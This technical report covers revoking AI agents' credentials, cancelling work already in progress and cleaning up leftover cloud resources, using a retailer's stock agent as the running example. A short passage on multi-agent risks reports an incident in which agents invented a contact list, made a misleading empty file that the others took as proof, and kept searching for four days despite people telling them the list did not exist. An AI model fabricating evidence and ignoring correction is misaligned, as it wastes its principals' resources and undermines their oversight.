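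On Friday the retailer withdraws the stock agent's delegation to the price checker. The accounts agent still needs prices, so the price checker should keep working for it. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give an exact rule for such cases. Let G be the whole network of delegations, and reach(G) the set of agents that some unbroken route connects to the principal. If the principal cuts link e, the agents that should lose authority are:

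T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The backslash means "leaving out", so an agent loses authority only if every route to it used the cut link. The table compares this rule with two common shortcuts: removing everything below the cut, and removing only what belongs to the retailer's own organisation below the cut.

| What the retailer cuts | Who should lose authority | Whole branch removed | Only the retailer's part removed |
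|---|---|---|---|
| Stock agent → price checker | Nobody | Price checker and freight agent | Price checker |
| The same link, if the accounts agent had never used the price checker | Price checker and freight agent | Price checker and freight agent | Price checker |
| Both links to the price checker | Price checker and freight agent | Price checker and freight agent | Price checker |

In the first row, removing the whole branch needlessly breaks the accounts agent's work. In the second, stopping at the organisation's boundary leaves the freight agent active without authority. The second mistake is easy to make because most revocation tools work within one organisation or one part of its systems.

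In the third row, the system must calculate the effect of both cuts together. If it checks the stock agent's link and the accounts agent's link separately, it will find each time that the price checker still has the other link. It will then remove nobody's authority, even though both links are gone.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on records from LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, and 13 of the 25 included an agent with more than one source of authority. They then simulated withdrawing a single link 1,960 times. Removing the whole branch gave the right answer in 35.7% of cases, and limiting removal to one organisation gave it in 49.0%. In all 320 cases where a shared agent had another valid route, VERA preserved the agent, while removing the branch cut it off.

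The researchers designed these workflows, so the percentages do not show how often real businesses would make either mistake. They also examined code from 28 public LangGraph applications and found 47 graphs, 31 of which had a component with more than one parent. That suggests sharing is common, although a link in such a graph may show only the order of the work rather than a grant of permission.

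VERA requires the organisation responsible for each link to sign it. The organisation that runs a subagent also signs a complete list of the links the subagent has accepted, so that nobody can hide a valid link to make an agent look cut off. The calculation takes about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents, and checking the signatures takes just under half a second.

The rule assumes that any one valid route is enough. If the retailer's policy required both the stock agent and the accounts agent to approve the price checker, cutting either link should stop it. The retailer must also apply the rule to each permission separately. If the stock agent let the price checker place orders and the accounts agent let it only read prices, cutting the stock agent's link should stop the ordering but not the reading. Each delegation needs its own credential, because a service cannot tell which agent's permission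 a shared token represents. If the retailer suspects someone has stolen the price checker's credentials, it should cut the price checker off completely, even though this interrupts legitimate work.

VERA determines who should lose authority but does not communicate the revocation. For the delay, Liu and colleagues suggest setting a budget of v(TTL + δ) operations, where v is the rate of operations, TTL is the lifetime of the credential or saved permission, and δ is the time the revocation takes to spread. If a subagent makes four calls a minute with a 60-minute token, and the revocation takes one minute to spread, the subagent could make up to 4 × 61 = 244 calls without authority. An organisation that finds this too high would need to reduce the rate, the lifetime or the delay.

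### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Pushed revocation depends on a message getting through, and no protocol can deliver one to an unreachable gateway. With a heartbeat, the service accepts a credential only while it keeps receiving a regular signal, so the credential works as a lease that lapses unless somebody renews it.

Suppose a gateway requires a heartbeat every five minutes and allows a gap of up to ten. The last heartbeat arrives at 16:58, and the retailer ends the task at 17:00. The gateway stops accepting the credential at 17:08, even if its connection to the retailer has failed, because it only has to measure the time since the last heartbeat. The credential can work for at most about ten minutes after the task ends, plus any delay in delivering the last heartbeat.

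An agent that sends its own heartbeat can keep renewing its access forever if it gets stuck in a loop. The signal should come from a system or person with current information on whether the task is still open, such as the retailer's task-tracking system or a manager who confirms the work each morning. AULA's call-home clause follows a similar principle.

However, a fault in the sender stops legitimate work. Allowing a longer silence makes these interruptions rarer but keeps the credential usable for longer after the heartbeats stop, the same trade-off as with token lifetimes. The service must also support heartbeats, and the supplier's ordinary API key does not. The retailer could get much the same effect by having an intermediary hold the key and pass on the agent's orders only while it receives heartbeats.

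### How often access outlives the task

Companies that sell access controls have produced most of the available figures. 1Password, which sells password and credential management, commissioned an online survey of 1,000 full-time employees at American firms with at least 250 staff. The survey ran from 26 May to 3 June 2026. Half the respondents worked in IT or security, and half were developers or engineers. Atwell reports that 40% of the developers gave agents persistent access, which the company defines as access that nobody revokes when a task is completed. Of all respondents, 34% said their companies had failed to replace credentials belonging to programs or had left them active longer than intended. That question covered ordinary software as well as AI agents.

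On 29 September, Delinea (2026), which sells identity security, published a survey of 2,254 IT and security leaders in eight countries whose organisations used AI and had at least 500 employees. According to Help Net Security, 42% of these leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Some organisations revoked permissions on a schedule, waited for an audit or relied on employees to disconnect the tools. In a separate Delinea (2026) survey of more than 2,000 IT decision-makers, published in March, 59% said they lacked a workable alternative to permanent privileged access for AI agents and other software.

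These surveys have similar findings, but none of them measures how many credentials remain valid after a task ends. An organisation without automatic removal may still remove access by hand, and an agent that works every day may reasonably have persistent access. The sellers also have an interest in describing a problem that their products address. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* notes that 1Password is building a broker to tie each credential to a particular agent and to the person who authorised it.

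Many organisations probably leave agents' access in place by default. To find out how often this leaves an orphaned credential, researchers would need to sample finished tasks and check which of their credentials still worked a day, a week and a month later.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

A large theft in August 2025 showed how much damage stolen long-lived tokens can do. Many customers of Drift, a sales chatbot from the software company Salesloft, had connected it to their Salesforce accounts, which hold sales and support records. Drift kept OAuth tokens for those connections. According to Salesloft's account of the investigation, an intruder had access to its GitHub account, where it stored its code, between March and June 2025. The intruder later entered Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens.

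Google's threat intelligence team reported that the intruder used the tokens to copy data from many Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August, and then searched that data for more credentials. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Cloudflare, an internet services company and one of the victims, found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all.

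Many customers were still using Drift, so ending access when a task finished would not have protected them. Shorter-lived credentials, or limits on where a token could be used, would have been more relevant. A customer that had stopped using Drift but left the connection active would have faced the same risk for no benefit.

The credentials inside the stolen records pose a problem more like the retailer's. Someone may paste a key into a support message to get help with a fault, and the key can stay valid long after the support team closes the case. Revoking Drift's tokens cut off the intruder's route into Salesforce, but each company still had to search its own records for other keys the intruder might have copied and disable them one by one.

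## Jobs and requests already in motion

Disabling a key stops any work that has to present the key again, but it may not stop work that has already passed the check. Suppose the retailer disables the supplier key at 17:00 on Friday. Its nightly job sends the key with each new order, so the job will fail at 02:00 on Saturday. But suppose the agent also sent a $2,500 order at 16:59, and the supplier's system checked the key and put the order in a queue. At 17:04 the supplier's order program takes the order from the queue and books it without checking the key again.

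Other kinds of work can continue in the same way. A callback, which is a program set to run when something happens, such as new stock arriving, may run weeks after the agent set it up. A provider can turn a reservation into a purchase. If the agent set up a standing order on the supplier's system, the supplier can repeat it without any message from the retailer. A subagent may already have handed part of its task to another company.

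### What a cancellation request achieves

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to call outside tools. The calling program is the client, and the program that provides the tool is the server. In the November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025), either side could send a notice that an earlier request "should be terminated", with the request's identifier and an optional reason. Under the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a sender that has waited too long should cancel the request and stop waiting. Over a web connection, the client cancels by closing the stream on which the answer would have arrived, so it loses its most direct way of learning what happened. The retailer's final account includes a typical result, the second machine, whose state is unknown because the request timed out.

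Some tools take too long for a client to wait for the result. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of a database migration, which is also the retailer's task. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, an optional extension, lets the server reply with a reference number and keep working. The client can use that number to check the task's status or request cancellation.

A cancelled status doesn't prove that the work has stopped. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) point out that cancellation in MCP Tasks is cooperative and may not take effect immediately. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to pass tasks to each other, likewise specifies only an attempt to cancel. Zhu and Wang consider this design necessary because a remote provider may already have done something it cannot reverse, but it is a mistake to treat the acknowledgement as evidence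 that everything the task started has stopped. They cite *Stop Means Stop*, a study of agent frameworks, which found that some work continued after cancellation or a timeout and some ran again.

After cancelling, the retailer should therefore check the supplier's order list for an order, or the cloud provider's inventory for a machine, since that is where the effect would appear.

### From a grant to its effect

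Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, traces the path from a permission to its result in five stages. For the 16:59 order, they are:

1. **Grant.** The retailer gives the agent the right to order from the supplier, and the key serves as proof.
2. **Authorisation.** At 16:59 the supplier's system checks the key and permits this particular order.
3. **Carrier.** The message in the queue carries that permission forward. A carrier can also be a callback, a retry or a half-finished request.
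4. **Last preventable point.** Until the order program books the order, somebody can still stop it. The paper calls this point the effect frontier.
5. **Effect.** The supplier's records show a booked order.

Dispatching the goods is a separate effect, with its own last moment when it can be prevented. A phone call on Saturday morning may still keep the goods in the warehouse, even though it is far too late to stop the booking.

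The stages help to separate three conditions that people often describe with the same word, "stopped".

| Condition | What it means | The retailer's position |
|---|---|---|
| No new use | The grant cannot produce another authorisation | The supplier refuses new orders sent with the key |
| Effect closure | Nothing already authorised can cause an effect the retailer would reject | No unwanted order can still reach the supplier's books |
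| Complete stillness | Nothing already authorised can cause any further effect | No order of any kind is still on its way |

Complete stillness guarantees effect closure but isn't necessary for it, because harmless work may continue. Neither prevents someone from using the grant again. Santos-Grueiro argues that authority under a grant has ended only when there is no new use and every authorisation already issued has reached effect closure.

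Effect closure depends on which effects the retailer would reject. If it accepts any order the agent sent before 17:00, the queued message is not a problem. If it wants no order booked after 17:00, the message could still cause an unwanted effect. The instruction to reorder "until Friday at 17:00" is ambiguous, so a careful retailer would specify whether the deadline applies to sending or booking.

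### The Kafka test

Kafka stores streams of messages on a group of servers called brokers. An access list records which programs may write to each stream. Santos-Grueiro removed a program's permission to write and tested three points at which an administrator might reasonably consider the revocation complete.

When Kafka reports that it has deleted the permission, some brokers may not have applied the deletion yet. In all 10 trials, a broker that was behind accepted a write that the new rules forbade.

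Waiting until every broker has applied the deletion blocks new requests, but a request that was already approved can still go through. Santos-Grueiro showed this by pausing a write request just after a broker had approved it, waiting for all the brokers to apply the deletion, and then releasing the request. The write succeeded because nothing checked the request again after it was approved. The experiment's original model had treated waiting for every broker as sufficient.

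The third point comes from a program called Effect Fence, which closes that path as follows:

1. Each request records which version of the permission was in force when the broker checked it.
2. A request under the current version takes a marker and holds it until the write is finished.
3. Revocation closes that version, so no further request can take a marker under it.
4. The fence waits until no old markers remain and every broker has shown that it applied the deletion since it last started.
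5. Only then does the fence report that the revocation is complete.

In 10 trials, no forbidden write took effect after the fence reported success, and all 10 authorised writes finished. A write that already holds a marker can still take effect, but only before that report. The administrator can therefore rely on the report to know when the old permission has stopped having effects, without having to recall work that is nearly done.

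The mechanism must both close the old version and wait for earlier requests. Closing the old version without waiting left the path open in all eight runs, as did waiting once while still admitting new requests. A cruder mechanism that held up every write on the lead broker closed the path, but it also blocked programs unrelated to the revocation.

The full fence cut Kafka's writes per second by 18.9% with 32 simultaneous writers and by 15.0% with 128. Those figures are rough because the experiment did not control the load on the host computer. Once the brokers' information was up to date, the typical wait between deletion and the fence's report was about 19 milliseconds. The larger obstacle is that the fence has to attach to Kafka's own writing process, so customers of a Kafka service run by someone else could not install it.

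The test covered one program, one stream and a fixed group of brokers, with no network failures. The deliberate pause showed that a late write is possible, but the test did not measure how often one would happen. In ordinary use, the time between the check and the write is probably very short. A queue that clears overnight, or a callback that waits for a delivery, can lengthen that time to hours or weeks.

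### Fixing the details, checking again or waiting

A fence is one of three ways to close a late path. The best choice depends on what can change after the original check.

An agent can limit its authorisation to the exact details it approved. On GitHub, a service for storing and reviewing code, an agent may approve a change and then ask GitHub to merge it, but someone can alter the code in between. GitHub's own interface lets a program make the merge conditional on the code being the exact version it approved. In 25 tests with altered code, GitHub refused every merge that carried this condition. The MCP tool that Santos-Grueiro tested could not pass this condition to GitHub, and in a separate run it merged the altered code.

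This problem may affect other agent tools. Santos-Grueiro traced a safety control through 20 operations, from the provider's own interface to the tool an agent would use. The tool kept the control intact in 11 operations, omitted it in two, weakened it in two and moved it to a different decision point in five. An agent can therefore lack a safeguard that the same provider offers to ordinary programs.

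The provider can also check permission again just before a request takes effect. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, normally doesn't do this for a request it has already admitted. When Santos-Grueiro paused such a request and deleted the permission behind it, Kubernetes refused new requests but still saved the result of the old one in all 30 trials. A second check before the save stopped all 30 old requests. A small gap remained between the check and the save because they were separate steps.

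Waiting suits work that will not go through another check. In NATS, another messaging system, Santos-Grueiro deleted the waiting messages and confirmed that the relevant counters read zero. In all 30 trials, a program that had already received one of the messages still published its result. Tracking that program and waiting for it to finish solved the problem. So the retailer shouldn't treat an empty queue as proof that all work has finished.

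The retailer could use the first method without any new technology if the supplier accepts conditions on an order. It could mark an order "void unless booked by 17:00 on Friday", and the deadline would stay with the order in the queue. This would work only if the supplier's order program reads the field containing the deadline.

### Ending one authority across several providers

The Kafka fence covers a single system, whereas the retailer's agent has work at a scheduler, a supplier, a cloud provider and a freight company. Checking with each of them separately isn't enough, because an order may be in transit between them. If the scheduler has just sent an order that the supplier hasn't yet received, the scheduler can accurately report that it has nothing left to send, and the supplier that nothing has arrived.

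Zhu and Wang propose a protocol to close this gap, which they call root-scoped quiescence. A root is an original source of authority, such as the retailer's grant to the stock agent. The aim is to prove that one root can no longer cause anything new, while work under other roots continues. The protocol has six main steps:

1. **End the old authority.** A permanent record marks the grant as retired. From then on, nobody can issue or extend a permission under it. The same record fixes the list of providers that must respond and the messages already sent.
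2. **Find what depends on it.** This includes keys, tasks, queued messages, timed jobs, callbacks and reservations.
3. **Block it at each provider.** Each provider installs a fence that refuses anything arriving later under the retired grant. A request may get through after the authority ends but before the fence is in place, and the provider must issue a receipt for each one.
4. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message has a unique number and must have exactly one recorded ending: accepted, refused or expired. Matching totals would be too weak a test, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.
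5. **Keep work that has other support.** Suppose the retailer shares a price-checking subagent with another company. If the other company's authority is sufficient for a particular job, the protocol can switch the job to that authority in a single step, without widening what the job may do. If the job needed both companies' approval, it must stop.
6. **Combine the providers' signed reports.** The result is "quiescent", "not quiescent" if some old work is known to be live, or "indeterminate" if the evidence is incomplete.

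The fifth step resembles VERA's rule for shared subagents, but Zhu and Wang add a way to handle what those subagents had already sent under the old grant.

Tests of the protocol covered 17 cases. In the most informative ones, a worker program scheduled an action, acknowledged a request to cancel it, and then tried to carry it out anyway. The action went through in both cases that relied on cancellation alone, and in the one case where the authority had ended but the provider had no fence. The provider refused the action in both cases where the authority had ended and the fence was in place. The fence also worked after a restart and against a program using an out-of-date copy of the records.

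All 17 cases produced the expected outcome. A separately written checker agreed with every one and rejected all 44 deliberately falsified records. However, the test was a simulation with no outside provider, and its "effects" were harmless entries in a file. Zhu and Wang also set the expected outcomes themselves, so a perfect score shows that the software follows their design, not that real suppliers or MCP servers would behave that way.

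The protocol can't give a positive result for a provider that reveals nothing about pending work and offers no fence or reliable expiry. Two such providers could look identical from outside while only one still had an order waiting. The correct result is "indeterminate", however long the retailer waits. Many ordinary suppliers probably fall into this group today, which limits the protocol's immediate use. An "indeterminate" result is still useful, because most cleanup scripts would record silence as success.

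### The 02:00 job and the 16:59 order

The 02:00 job is the easier case because it has not yet sent the supplier a request. Somebody should delete the schedule before 02:00 and confirm that the job is gone from the scheduler's list. If they delete it a few seconds late, a run may already have started, and deleting the schedule may not stop it. They would then need to find the running program, stop it or let it finish, and then check the supplier's order list. Disabling the supplier key is a second way to block the order, unless the run has already sent it.

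The 16:59 order has left the retailer's systems. What the retailer can do at 17:10 depends on what the supplier can show.

| Supplier's answer at 17:10 | Result | What the retailer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The order program refused the order | Closed | Keep the confirmation |
| The order is still in the queue | Live | Ask the supplier to withdraw it, and get confirmation |
| The supplier booked the order at 17:04 | Effect complete | Keep the goods or ask for a cancellation |
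| The supplier cannot say | Unknown | Set aside $2,500, avoid reordering the same goods, and check again |

Whether a late booking binds the retailer is a legal question, and a technical result of "closed" or "live" doesn't answer it.

A retry can duplicate an order. If the agent's first message timed out at 16:58, it may have sent the same order again at 16:59, and both copies may be in the queue. In a NATS test, Santos-Grueiro found that repeated delivery of one authorised request produced two lasting results in all 10 trials. Giving both deliveries the same identifier reduced this to one, but a repeat went through once the system no longer stored the identifier. The agent should therefore give each purchase its own order number and reuse that number for retries, and the retailer should ask how long the supplier's system keeps it.

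### Jobs and subagents with no end date

The nightly job causes trouble only because it has no end date. A scheduler could give every new job a default lifetime, so that a forgotten job would expire like a lease. With a seven-day default, a job the agent created at 10:00 on Wednesday would still run five times after the Friday deadline. If each run ordered $3,000 of stock, the retailer would face $15,000 of unwanted orders, compared with about $90,000 if the job had no end date and nobody noticed it for a month.

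A default lifetime is therefore a useful backstop, but the job should end when the task does. When creating the job, the agent could set it to expire at the task's deadline, or the job could check before each run that the task is still open. The check also stops the job if the task ends before its deadline. If the job can't confirm whether the task is open, it should place no order and alert someone at the retailer.

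Subagents need similar limits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a time limit on each agent's life, after which an abandoned agent shuts down without a stop signal. This is particularly valuable when the supervising agent has crashed and may have been unable to send one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also proposes caps on how many subagents may run at once, how often they may call outside services, and how much computing power they may use. The framework also requires a permission change during a task to interrupt the agents already working on it, since a check made only at the start would miss the change.

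The same framework describes a case from mid-2025 in which four agents were organising an event together and one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file whose name suggested that it contained the list, and the rest took the file as proof that the list was real. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them that no list existed. The search used more than eight hours of each agent's time before a person stopped it. People were still observing these agents, so this was not an orphaned process, but it shows that "until you find it" is a weak end condition when nobody has confirmed that there is anything to find.

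Continued activity is a poor reason to extend a time limit indefinitely. Under the July 2026 specification of the Model Context Protocol, a client may restart its timeout clock whenever the server reports progress, but it should always enforce a maximum. Without that maximum, a server could keep extending the limit by reporting progress, just as an agent could by sending its own heartbeat.

### Cancelling and compensating

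Cancellation prevents an effect that has not happened yet. Once the effect has happened, the retailer can only compensate for it, which means taking a further action to reduce or offset the result. The dividing line is the last preventable point, and it differs from one effect to the next:

- **Future runs of the 02:00 job:** the retailer can cancel them by deleting the schedule.
- **An order waiting in the queue:** the supplier may be able to withdraw it before booking.
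- **A booked order still in the warehouse:** the retailer can no longer prevent the booking, but it may prevent dispatch if the supplier agrees.
- **Goods already delivered:** the retailer can return them if the terms allow, and may have to pay for freight and restocking.
- **A message that disclosed confidential prices:** the retailer can ask the recipient to delete it, but it can't make anyone forget the figures.

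Compensation rarely restores the earlier position in full. Suppose the supplier takes back the $3,000 Saturday order but charges 10% for restocking, and return freight costs $150. The retailer has lost $450 and some staff time. Santos-Grueiro therefore counts an unwanted effect as a failure even if somebody reverses it later. That is the right standard for testing whether a revocation worked, though a business may reasonably accept an occasional $450 loss if preventing it would cost more.

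The retailer should first close the routes by which new orders can arrive, then wait for or account for the orders already sent, and only then reverse the ones that went through. If it cancels the booked order while a duplicate is still in the queue, the supplier may book the goods again an hour later. Each reversal should quote the original order number so that a repeated request does not produce two returns or two refunds.

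Reversing an order is also a new action that needs its own authority. Zhu and Wang treat compensation as a separate workflow with separate permission, which their protocol doesn't supply. The stock agent's authority to order goods ended at 17:00 on Friday, and it never included authority to accept a restocking charge. If the agent sends the cancellation at 17:10, it is using a permission the retailer has withdrawn, even if the retailer wants the order cancelled.

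## Cloud resources left running

Deleting the nightly job stops the orders but does not remove the rented machine or its disk. An ordinary cloud rental has no link to the customer's task, so the provider keeps charging until somebody ends the rental. If nobody does, the retailer's machine will cost 90 × 24 × $0.80 = $1,728 in the 90 days after the Friday deadline, and the disk another $150. The timed-out request may also have created a second machine, which would add $1,728. The first machine and its disk together cost only about $21 a day, which few people would notice on a company's cloud bill.

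### What remains after someone deletes the machine

Deleting the machine doesn't necessarily delete everything that came with it. Amazon Web Services' (AWS) *How instance termination works* explains that deleting a machine erases its working memory and any temporary storage on it. A reserved public address is detached from the machine, but the customer still holds it. Each longer-lasting disk has a setting that determines whether it is deleted with the machine. By default, AWS deletes the disk that holds the operating system and keeps all the others, according to its *How can I prevent my Amazon EBS volumes from deletion*.

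If the retailer's 500 GB disk is one of those others, the retailer will still pay $50 a month for the unused disk after deleting the machine. AWS also keeps charging for reserved addresses and snapshots (saved copies of a disk) after the customer deletes the machine and the original disk. It advises customers to check its other regions too, since a forgotten machine may be running there.

Microsoft's *Find and delete unattached Azure managed and unmanaged disks* describes a more cautious default, which keeps attached disks when a customer deletes a machine, to prevent accidental data loss. Customers can choose in advance to have a disk deleted with its machine, unless several machines share the disk.

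These defaults are sensible, because losing the only copy of the stock records would cost far more than $50 a month, but they mean that whoever cleans up must handle each resource separately. It helps to list the disks, addresses and snapshots before deleting the machine, while the provider's records still show which ones belong to it.

A request that seems to fail can also leave a resource running. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes a service that Amazon uses to create sandboxes, which are isolated environments where coding agents run commands during training. If the program requesting a sandbox gave up after the cluster had accepted the request, the sandbox could still start with nothing waiting for it, while a retry created another. At the peak of one stress test, there were at least 4,181 more live sandboxes than places for agents to use them.

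The solution was to make the service responsible for cleanup even after the requesting program has gone. The service finishes creating each sandbox, then keeps it for another user or deletes it. If the cluster returns an error, the service looks for the sandbox by name and deletes it only if it carries that request's identifier. It retries any deletion the cluster has not confirmed. The retailer could handle its timed-out machine the same way, by giving every request its own identifier and searching the provider's inventory for that identifier.

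Yan and colleagues compared Sandman with other systems by sending each one 300 requests to create a sandbox and cancelling them at random moments. Sandman left nothing behind, whereas OpenSandbox, an open-source alternative, left sandboxes running for 191 of 215 cancelled requests. The comparison is not neutral, because the researchers built Sandman and tuned it more than the others. They also gave OpenSandbox's sandboxes a four-hour lifetime, and with the default of ten minutes the leftovers would have disappeared much sooner.

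### Leases

A lifetime that the user can extend is a lease. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines one as a contract giving its holder "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". Gray and Cheriton used leases to keep copies of files consistent across a network. While a workstation held a lease on a file, it could read its own copy without checking with the central server, and the server needed the workstation's approval before letting anyone change the file. If the workstation crashed, the server only had to wait for the lease to expire before allowing the change.

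Short leases added little to the server's load. If a workstation reads files R times a second and a lease lasts t seconds, each check with the server covers 1 + Rt reads on average. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second, so a ten-second lease covered 9.64 reads and cut checking traffic to about a tenth of what checking on every read would produce. The server's total load was 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired.

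A one-hour lease on the retailer's machine could work as follows:

1. The agent rents the machine through a lease manager, a program that runs elsewhere and records when the lease ends.
2. While the task is open, the agent renews the lease every 20 minutes.
3. The agent renews at 11:00 and crashes at 11:05.
4. No further renewal arrives, and at 12:00 the manager shuts the machine down.

The machine costs at most $0.80 after the last renewal, even if nobody notices the crash. An abandoned machine can cost at most its hourly price multiplied by the length of the lease, so a 24-hour lease would raise the limit to $19.20. As with a credential's heartbeat, the manager should accept renewals only while the task is open.

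A network fault can block a lease renewal that the retailer still wants. The lease manager can't distinguish an agent it can't reach from one that has crashed. Gray and Cheriton's workstations lost little from this because they could request a new lease once the network recovered, but a machine halfway through moving a database could lose hours of work.

Early renewal gives some protection. If the agent renews a one-hour lease every 20 minutes, and retries every minute after a failure, a fault has to last about 40 minutes before the lease can lapse. The manager can also end the lease in two stages, stopping the machine first and deleting its disk a week later. If the provider doesn't charge for a stopped machine, the extra week costs about $12 for the disk, which is a reasonable price for being able to resume the move.

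Very short leases can cost more than they save. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) estimated that, under one AWS pricing model, shutting down an agent's sandbox after every tool call would cut the charge for running it by 65%. But repeatedly saving and restoring the sandbox's contents would raise the total to 4.9 times the cost of leaving it on. For most rented machines, a lease of an hour or so avoids this problem and still keeps the possible waste small.

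Leases also depend on clocks. The holder can safely rely on a lease for slightly less than its full term, because the message granting it takes time to arrive and the holder's clock may differ from the grantor's. Gray and Cheriton subtract both amounts from the term. A few seconds hardly matter in a one-hour lease, but a badly wrong clock could shut down a machine early or let it run for days.

### Ownership records

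When a lease expires, the resource ends even if nobody knows what it was for. An ownership record lets someone find the resource and decide whether to keep it. The simplest such record is a tag, a label stored with the resource that might give the task's number, the person responsible and the end date.

Tags work best when the program that creates a resource also writes the tag. TianPan.co's *Credentials Residue*, an opinion piece by a practitioner, recommends rejecting any new resource that lacks an agent identifier. It argues that agents create many resources while running, and that these don't appear in the configuration files engineers review and later use for removal. The piece offers no measurements, but its reasoning is sound. A company that starts tagging only with its next agent still has to search by hand for whatever its older agents created.

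*TestJack* (2026), a study of tests for coding agents, includes cleanup instructions that show how tags work in practice. They concern containers, which are packaged programs that run separately from one another, and images, the stored files from which containers start:

1. Label each container and image with the task and trial when creating it.
2. After the trial, stop and remove every container with that label.
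3. Remove the images and storage made for the trial, but keep the task's base image if the next trial may need it.
4. List everything that still has the label, and report any leftovers.

The labels keep the cleanup from affecting the user's other containers. However, an unlabelled container would not appear in the final check's list, so the cleanup would look complete even if one remained.

In Kubernetes, an owner reference records that one object belongs to another. When the owner disappears, a process called garbage collection automatically deletes the objects that belonged to it, unless they have another owner that still exists. Sandman uses these references to connect each sandbox to the training program. In the stress test, garbage collection removed 5,904 sandboxes that nothing else had cleaned up, but only when the training program ended. Objects left behind can therefore remain for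 weeks if their owner runs that long.

Garbage collection could also delete a record in Kubernetes while leaving the real disk at the cloud provider. A finalizer prevents this by delaying the record's removal until another program has finished its cleanup. For the retailer's disk, the steps would be:

1. Someone asks Kubernetes to delete the disk's record.
2. Kubernetes marks the record for deletion but keeps it, because it has a finalizer.
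3. The program responsible for disks deletes the real one at the provider.
4. That program removes the finalizer, and Kubernetes deletes the record.

If the responsible program is broken or no longer installed, the record stays stuck at the second step. An administrator can remove the finalizer by hand, but should check the provider's inventory first, because removing it lets the record disappear even if the resource is still running and incurring charges.

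Errors in the provider's records can also block deletion. In a 2020 thread on Microsoft's support forum, a customer could not delete a disk and some network resources because their records pointed to a machine that was no longer valid. The billing system still treated the machine as active and charged for it. Repeating the delete command is unlikely to help then, and the customer needs the provider to correct its records.

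### Periodic sweeps

A sweep looks for resources that the other methods missed. Let E be everything that exists in the retailer's accounts and C everything that a live task claims. The suspects are E \ C, the resources that exist but have no live task behind them. A careful sweep would go through these steps:

1. List every machine, disk, address, snapshot and file store, in every region and account.
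2. List what each live task claims.
3. Subtract the second list from the first.
4. Ask the recorded owner about each suspect, or stop it and wait for a complaint.
5. Delete the suspects that nobody needs, and check that they have gone.

A sweep that reads the claims before the inventory can mistake a new machine for an orphan. Suppose it reads the claims at 10:00 and the inventory at 10:05, and a new task claims and creates a machine at 10:02. The sweep will see the machine but not its claim. This mistake cannot happen if every task records its claim before creating anything and the sweep reads the inventory first.

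The time between sweeps also limits the cost. A weekly sweep would find the retailer's machine within 168 hours, after it had cost at most $134.40, though charges would continue until an answer arrived. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that Sandman has no periodic sweep, which leaves it exposed to any leak its designers did not foresee.

Low activity is poor evidence that a resource is an orphan. In the Sandman traces, sandboxes sat idle for 74% to 91% of their lifetimes while a model chose its next action. A sweep that deleted every idle machine would interrupt many agents that were still working. Being unattached is stronger evidence that a disk is an orphan, but the disk may still hold someone's only backup.

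The table compares how the three methods cope with four common problems.

| Problem | Lease | Ownership record | Sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resource has no tag | Lapses anyway, if it has a lease | Search by tag misses it | Finds it, but may not identify its owner |
| Several tasks share the resource | Must continue until the last task stops renewing | Must list every task | Needs every task's claim |
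| The resource is in another party's account | Works only if that party offers leases | Retailer may be unable to add or read tags | Misses it, unless that party provides a list |
| Something blocks the deletion | Charges continue after the lease lapses | Record may be stuck, or disappear too early | Finds it again each time, until a person fixes the cause |

Leases are the best default for machines, because they work even when the agent has crashed and nobody is paying attention. They are much less suitable for the only copy of important data, so the retailer should rely on tags and sweeps for disks. None of the three would reliably find the software trial, so the retailer still needs the log of the agent's tool calls.

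### How much companies spend on unused resources

The most recent broad estimate comes from Flexera, which sells tools for managing cloud costs. Its 2026 report puts waste at 29% of spending on rented infrastructure and platforms, the first rise in five years. TechInformed reports that the survey's 753 cloud decision-makers and users estimated for themselves how much spending was avoidable or produced nothing useful, so the figure reflects their judgment rather than an audit of their bills.

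Waste here includes machines that are in use but larger than necessary, so orphaned resources account for only part of the 29%. The 2021 estimate was 30%, and Flexera points out that similar percentages now represent more money because budgets have grown. The company attributes the latest rise partly to AI workloads. That may be right, but running AI models is itself expensive, and the survey doesn't separate that cost from the cost of resources that AI agents created and left running.

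### Names that somebody else can take over

Most leftover resources cost more the longer they stay, but deleting a storage bucket (an online file store with its own name and web address) can be more dangerous than keeping it. After it is deleted, someone else may be able to register the same name, and any software that still uses the old address will then fetch the new owner's files.

*8 Million Requests Later*, published in 2025 by the security company watchTowr, tested this on a large scale. The researchers searched for references to Amazon storage buckets that no longer existed, concentrating on governments, large companies and major open-source projects. They registered about 150 of the abandoned names and recorded the requests they received. Over two months, the buckets received more than 8 million requests, some from government and military networks, banks and large companies. The requests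 were for software updates, programs, virtual machine images and templates for setting up cloud accounts.

An attacker who had registered the same buckets could have answered requests with harmful files. One bucket had supplied components for building other software, and requests for files of that kind exceeded a million. Another had held the installer for Houseparty, a social app that closed in 2021, yet requests still came from almost 3,000 internet addresses. A third had been dropped from its project's documentation in March 2015, about nine years before watchTowr registered it.

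The number of requests can overstate the number of possible victims, because one program may ask for the same file thousands of times. Some programs also check a file's digital signature and would have rejected a substitute. The researchers chose buckets that were likely to attract attention, so the typical abandoned bucket is probably less dangerous. They served no malicious files, and Amazon later made nearly all of the names unavailable for reuse. Still, the study is strong evidence that software can depend on a bucket name for years after the owner has forgotten it.

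Suppose the retailer's agent stored a table of product codes in a bucket, and the new database downloads the table every morning. If the retailer deletes the bucket but not the download, a stranger could take the bucket's name and supply false codes. The retailer should first check the access log and change every program that uses the bucket. It can then delete the files but keep the empty bucket, to hold the name, until the requests stop.

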